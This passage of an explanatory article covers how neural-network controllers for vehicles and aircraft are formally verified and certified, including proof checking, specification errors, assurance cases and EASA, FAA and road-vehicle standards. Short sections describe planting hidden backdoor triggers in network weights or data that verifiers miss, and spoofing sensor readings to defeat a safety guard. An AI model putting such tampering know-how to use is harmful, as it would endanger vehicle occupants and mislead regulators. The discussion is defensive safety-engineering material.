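A counterexample is checked by running the network on it, but rounding makes borderline cases hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Suppose the output must stay above zero, its true minimum is 0.00005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool could prove the property while another submitted the input that produces this minimum as a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

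Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly within the specified range, and the organizers run the network on it with fixed reference software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and can refute another tool's proof. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot refute a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference software also rounds its results and a different version might lead to a different verdict.

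### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is no counterexample to check. One solution is for the verifier to record its reasoning so that a smaller, more reliable program can check that instead. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, only the checker then has to be correct, which is much easier to ensure than making a large program optimized for speed correct.

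Marabou's record is a tree. Each branch fixes a neuron as active or inactive and ends in a set of linear inequalities that have no solution. For example, x ≥ 0.8, y ≥ 0.5 and x + y ≤ 1 cannot all hold, because adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 1.3. The verifier has to find which inequalities to combine and in what proportions, but the checker only has to add them in those proportions and confirm the contradiction.

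*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of such a tree depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary proof steps, which saves memory and checking time.

Marabou's built-in proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could make it accept a faulty proof. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified proof checker for neural networks. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with a logic solver to produce proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. The proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases.

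The competition's organizers want to require checkable proofs eventually. These proofs would expose errors in the verifier, but they would still assume that the deployed network computes with exact arithmetic. A checker for closed-loop systems would also have to handle differential equations, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* lists this among the problems that still need new software libraries.

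### The specification

A correct proof can also be about the wrong property. In the best-documented case, the ACAS Xu networks, the ten standard properties concern the advisory or its score in a single situation. None of them requires the aircraft to stay apart, so even the proofs from the 2026 competition do not rule out the near mid-air collisions that Bak and Tran found by simulating whole encounters. The remedy is to specify a minimum distance between the aircraft and prove that the closed-loop system maintains it.

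Small mistakes in a specification can matter just as much. Sasaki and colleagues' description of VerticalCAS includes an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute, which makes the required rate 25 feet per second. If a tool used the printed unit, the simulated pilot would keep accelerating because the aircraft would never reach 1,500 feet per second. An aircraft that began by descending at 19.5 feet per second could be climbing at about 88 feet per second after ten seconds. A proof based on this motion would overestimate how far the aircraft moves away from the intruder.

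Tools can also interpret the same specification differently. The competition's original file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the format. The new format, introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. These prevent misreadings, but an engineer still has to choose the right property and the right numbers.

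The range in a specification can be so narrow that the proof has little practical value. One benchmark for indoor robots requires a network to classify an object correctly when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a moving robot's camera probably shakes much more than these amounts.

### Operation outside the verified range

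Even with a well-chosen specification, a proof can cover a much smaller range of conditions than the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as weather, roads and speeds, for which engineers design the vehicle and regulators approve it. The competition's cruise-control proof assumes that the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and neither is accelerating at the start. It does not cover a car that starts at 28 m/s or a lead car that is already braking.

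A monitor can compare the current state with the verified range and switch to a backup controller if the car leaves that range. The monitor must check every variable in the proof, because a state with the right gap and speeds is still outside the range if the lead car is braking. It cannot detect changes it does not measure, such as a change in road grip.

For camera networks, the range is much harder to define. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that recognized 96 percent of German signs in tests, but only 88 percent of Belgian and 81.5 percent of Chinese signs, even though the tests used only sign types that also appear in the German data. The competition's specifications for this network cover small changes to pictures of German signs, so even a complete set of proofs would not apply to a car in Belgium.

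### Manipulated sensors

An attacker can search for inputs that make a controller fail, which random errors may never produce. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 properties, each requiring that the network's classification stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the 45. Proofs of such properties would cover every manipulation within the pixel limit, but an attacker can make larger changes.

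Manipulated measurements can also cause a guard with a valid safety proof to fail. Suppose a guard for the car with 5 m/s² brakes allows for errors of up to 2 m, and an attacker makes every gap appear 15 m longer. At 20 m/s, the guard permits coasting down to a measured gap of 44 m. The true gap is then 29 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop. A statistical error bound from ordinary test drives doesn't protect against this attack, because a manipulated drive is not exchangeable with the test drives.

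One defense is to check whether measurements are physically plausible. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the gap should shrink by about 2 m per control period, so a sudden jump of 15 m indicates a fault or an attack. A false reading that drifts slowly could pass this check. Comparing the camera with an independent sensor such as radar is a stronger check, because an attacker would have to falsify both readings consistently.

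### Hidden triggers

Someone who can change a network's training data or weights can plant a hidden trigger, a rare condition that makes an otherwise normal network misbehave. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it because they seldom include that condition.

If a controller has only a few numerical inputs, a verifier may be able to check their entire range, including any trigger made up of input values. A verifier cannot check every possible input to a camera network, and proofs about small changes to ordinary photographs can easily miss a trigger. The networks of Szász and colleagues are even harder to check because their triggers depend on the computer running the network, not on the input. Jia and Rinard warn that a company may accept a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier has approved it.

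Engineers can reduce this risk by controlling who may change the data and weights, and by testing the network on the hardware and software it will use in operation. A guard adds protection because its safety proof does not depend on the network's weights. If a trigger made the network accelerate toward the car ahead, the guard would still brake in time, provided its measurements are correct and nobody has tampered with it.

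## How learned controllers are approved for aircraft and vehicles

A safety proof or a guard is not enough to get a learned controller approved. Regulators and safety engineers also want evidence that the brakes, sensors and computer match the assumptions in the proof, and that the developers have considered the hazards the proof leaves out. Developers usually collect this evidence in an assurance case.

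### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a tree whose top is a claim about the whole system, such as that a car will not hit the vehicle ahead. Narrower claims sit below it, with an argument for why they are enough to establish the top one. Each branch ends in evidence, which may be a proof, a test report or a record of how the developers collected their data.

Engineers also use the term "safety case" when the top claim is about safety. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), a safety case applies to a particular use in a specified environment. A case for motorways therefore does not cover city streets.

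For the braking controller, the top claim could be that the car never hits the vehicle ahead on any road in its operational design domain. The argument could be that a network inside a safe control envelope keeps the modeled car safe, and that the real car brakes and measures at least as well as the model assumes. The case then needs these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every controller inside the envelope keeps the gap positive | A proof in differential dynamic logic |
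| The network stays inside the envelope in every state of the invariant set | A verifier's proof, checked by a separate program |
| The deployed program computes almost the same actions as the verified network | A bound on rounding errors, and tests on the car's own computer |
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads with worn tires |
| The measured gap is at most 2 m too long | Comparisons with an independent sensor |
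| The vehicle ahead keeps its speed | None |

The last claim is false in ordinary traffic, so the case fails however good the proofs are. The engineer has to prove safety for a lead car that can brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the lead car can brake at 5 m/s² but the following car at only 4 m/s². The lead car needs 90 m to stop and the following car needs 112.5 m, so the gap must be more than 22.5 m, plus 3 m if the following car reacts one control period late. Under the original certificate, any positive gap would have counted as safe, because the closing speed is zero until the lead car brakes.

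The top claim is also no stronger than its weakest branch. If the claim about the sensor rests on a conformal bound that holds in 99 percent of drives, the case cannot support a figure above 99 percent for the whole car, even though two of its branches end in proofs.

### Why trained weights do not fit software certification

Developers of conventional aircraft software start with written requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it. For example, a requirement might be that the car starts braking at a measured gap of 54 m when it approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s. With brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, plus 2 m for the distance it travels in one control period and 2 m for measurement error. A programmer writes a line of code that compares the measured gap with the result of a formula, and a reviewer can find, read and test that line.

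SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the aviation standard for machine learning, states that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design, and that its details do not trace back to what the function is supposed to do. The cruise-control network from the verification competition, for example, has 1,600 weights between its five layers alone, and each can affect the action in many states.

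Code coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, also fails for neural networks. Engineers check that their tests run every part of a conventional program, since an untested part could hide an error. But a network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Retraining can also make a safe network unsafe without any change to its code.

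### What testing can show

Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a clean record a 5 percent chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n test runs without failing, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. A car that makes two trips a day would crash about twice a year at that rate.

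Certification engineers usually require a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

US roads see a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. That would take 1,000 cars six years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would have to drive about 470 million miles in total.

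Less serious events are quicker to measure. A fleet can show that an event happens less than once in 100,000 miles by driving 300,000 miles without one. But to estimate the rate of deaths from the rate of minor collisions, engineers have to assume a ratio between the two. The ratio for human drivers may not hold for self-driving cars, which may crash in different ways.

Developers of conventional flight software don't test it for a billion hours either. They follow a process that gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. Aviation standards define this strictness by design assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for functions whose failure would have minor effects. Level E is for functions whose failure would not affect safety.

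### Rules for aircraft

Neither Europe nor the United States has binding certification rules for machine learning in aircraft yet. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is furthest along. In November 2025 it published proposed specifications (EASA, 2026), which it wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March but EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

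EASA also classifies AI systems by the role people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's supervision, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft guidance paper that adds both reinforcement learning and Level 3.

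EASA wants developers to provide "learning assurance", which means evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives. Developers must document where their data came from, test the network on independent data, give numerical bounds on how well it handles new inputs, and show that it performs no worse once moved to the aircraft's computer. The last objective addresses the differences in arithmetic that Szász and colleagues exploited.

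EASA is exploring formal methods as a way to meet these objectives, but developers cannot assume that the agency will accept a proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but has no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods satisfy them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects. A developer who wants to use a network agrees with the FAA on what evidence is needed, and the two record the agreement in a document called an issue paper. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 and still labeled Version I, sets out principles instead of detailed rules. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the FAA's roadmap has no dates, while EASA's gives a date of around 2050 for fully autonomous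 airliners.

The FAA has told industry that it expects evidence on six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behavior inside and outside the intended range, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data. A network verifier could provide strong evidence on sensitivity, since it can bound the change in output over a range of inputs. Expected error depends on how often each input occurs, so the evidence for it has to be statistical.

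Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a common standard that both regulators could accept. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed in operation, and only up to level C. EASA's initial policy likewise excludes levels A and B and allows only offline learning from labeled examples. These limits exclude most of the controllers described so far, since their developers used reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table, so their training would qualify. But a wrong advisory could cause a collision, which would probably put the system above level C. EUROCAE plans to publish a study in June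 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

### A network that passed the FAA's process

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, took a small network through the issue-paper process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a low-criticality function (level D) because the pilot makes the final decision.

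According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the company described the network's design, operational design domain, training data and training procedure, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The agency did not relax those requirements even though the network was only one component of a larger system.

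This shows that a trained network can fit into the existing process, but it is weak evidence about networks that steer. A poor altitude recommendation wastes fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, whereas the guard or pilot supervising a steering network may have only seconds to react. The AI controllers that flew intercepts in the X-62 in 2026 did steer, but those were research flights on a military jet that did not need civil certification.

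### Approving a guard

Drone developers can also seek approval for a guard and treat the network as untrusted. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) standardizes the idea behind the Simplex architecture. It calls the backup controller a recovery function and splits the decision module into a safety monitor and a switch. It also adds an input manager, which checks whether the measurements are plausible and consistent with one another.

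These parts must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires, but the network does not have to. It can come from another industry or from a supplier who will not release the source code.

For the braking car, the recovery function would be full braking and the limit would be a gap of zero. If the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, the monitor has to act long before that limit, at the same measured gap of 54 m. Under F3269, developers also work out the guard's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can still deal with it. A car 30 m behind at 20 m/s is outside this coverage because it is already in the losing set.

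Under F3269, developers verify the guard by accepted engineering practices and do not have to prove anything about the network. A barrier function or an invariant set could support this verification. The appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an uncrewed aircraft's flight control. The standard was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft and is useful only where a simple and reliable recovery exists.

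### Standards for road vehicles

Under the main standards for cars, developers argue that the vehicle is safe and make most of the technical choices themselves. UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, is meant to standardize the quality of that argument. Philip Koopman, who helped develop it, said "We're not standardizing the product" in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

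The current edition, UL (2023), lists many topics that the argument must address, including biased training data, inaccurate simulation models and misleading sensor readings. If a developer excludes a condition such as snow from the operational design domain, the safety case must still explain what the car does when it snows unexpectedly. If the car stops in its lane, the developer needs evidence that this happens rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable. A proof can support one part of the safety case, but the developer must also justify the model that the proof relies on. UL 4600 leaves others to decide how much risk society should accept.

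ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in ordinary production cars as well as self-driving ones. It extends two older standards, one on malfunctions and one on systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. AI uses vary too much for the document to set detailed requirements that would guarantee low risk, so each project has to build its own assurance argument.

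Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a stop-sign detection network as an example. One requirement is to detect a sign in 95 percent of camera frames taken within 80 m of it. A network could meet this requirement by recognizing 19 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth completely, so the developer also has to consider whether the misses are concentrated on particular signs. Another requirement limits false detections to less than 1 percent of frames. At 10 frames per second, that still allows almost one every 10 s, so the car must combine several frames before it decides to brake.

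The evidence in the example starts with about 52,000 images from German roads. The car is meant for Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not use. They also add artificial rain, fog and glare. A tool called DeepCert then combines tests with formal verification to find how much haze the network tolerates before its performance falls below the requirement. The verification covers a mathematical model of haze, which may differ from real fog. More generally, the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* allows both tests and analysis of the learned model as evidence.

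In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety regulator can investigate defects afterward. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis that rely on neural networks, uses its driving record as part of its evidence of safety. It reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the record is too short to compare death rates.

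In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The regulator had been investigating these collisions. In December 2025, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It addressed both problems with software updates.

### Retraining after approval

After such an update, it may be unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, and its first approvals will cover only learned systems. This excludes retraining during operation, as in Neural Simplex, but a developer can still retrain the network offline and seek approval for the new version.

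EASA likewise wants a fixed model under strict version control. If the developer changes the development environment or the computer that runs the model, an impact analysis must determine which objectives to assess again. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. It also provides for regular review of the assurance argument, even if the network stays the same.

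The tree makes this analysis easier. Retraining the braking network affects the claim that it stays inside the envelope and the claim about the deployed program. The brake tests and the proof about the envelope remain valid. The developer must rerun the network verifier, which takes only minutes for cruise control, and repeat the checks on the car's computer. If the network now follows other cars more closely, the camera may need new tests too. A case that relied on 300 million test miles would be much weaker after retraining, because strictly those miles are evidence only about the old version.

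F3269 gives developers the most freedom. According to ASTM, developers can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. As with Simplex, the safety argument for the guard does not depend on the network's weights.

UL 4600 also covers updates. Developers monitor the vehicle in use with safety performance indicators, which Edge Case Research (2020) describes as a way to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. For the braking car, one indicator could be the lowest deceleration recorded under full braking. A reading of 3.5 m/s² would contradict the 4 m/s² claimed in the safety case, and the developer could correct the case before a crash.

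### Proofs or operating evidence

Engineers disagree about whether to require a proof for critical functions. The strongest reason to require one is that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A network can also pass many checks and still contain a rare, fatal error, as the ACAS Xu networks did.

In its presentation, the committee behind ARP6983 instead equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, backed by a controlled development process. Supporters can point out that regulators already approve conventional flight software largely on the basis of its development process, without a proof that it is correct. They can also argue that a proof covers only the hazards someone thought to specify. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that safety problems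 are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. Waymo's recalls fit this argument, since a proof about following distance would not have covered the problems with gates or school buses.

However, the comparison with conventional software has a weakness, because reviewers can read ordinary code and trace it to requirements, but they cannot interpret a network's weights, even when the development process is good. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a similar concern at the FAA, which thinks the draft standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the deployed model too little. The FAA's position falls between the two sides, because a model can be evaluated without being proved correct.

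The evidence needed for approval depends largely on the network's function. An emergency-braking network that receives the gap and the speeds as numbers is small enough to verify over its whole input range in minutes, so there is little reason to accept process evidence alone. Nobody can write a complete specification for a camera network that measures the gap, so developers have to rely on measured errors. Regulators have not yet had to settle the hardest cases, because EASA's initial policy and the first edition of ARP6983 both exclude levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.
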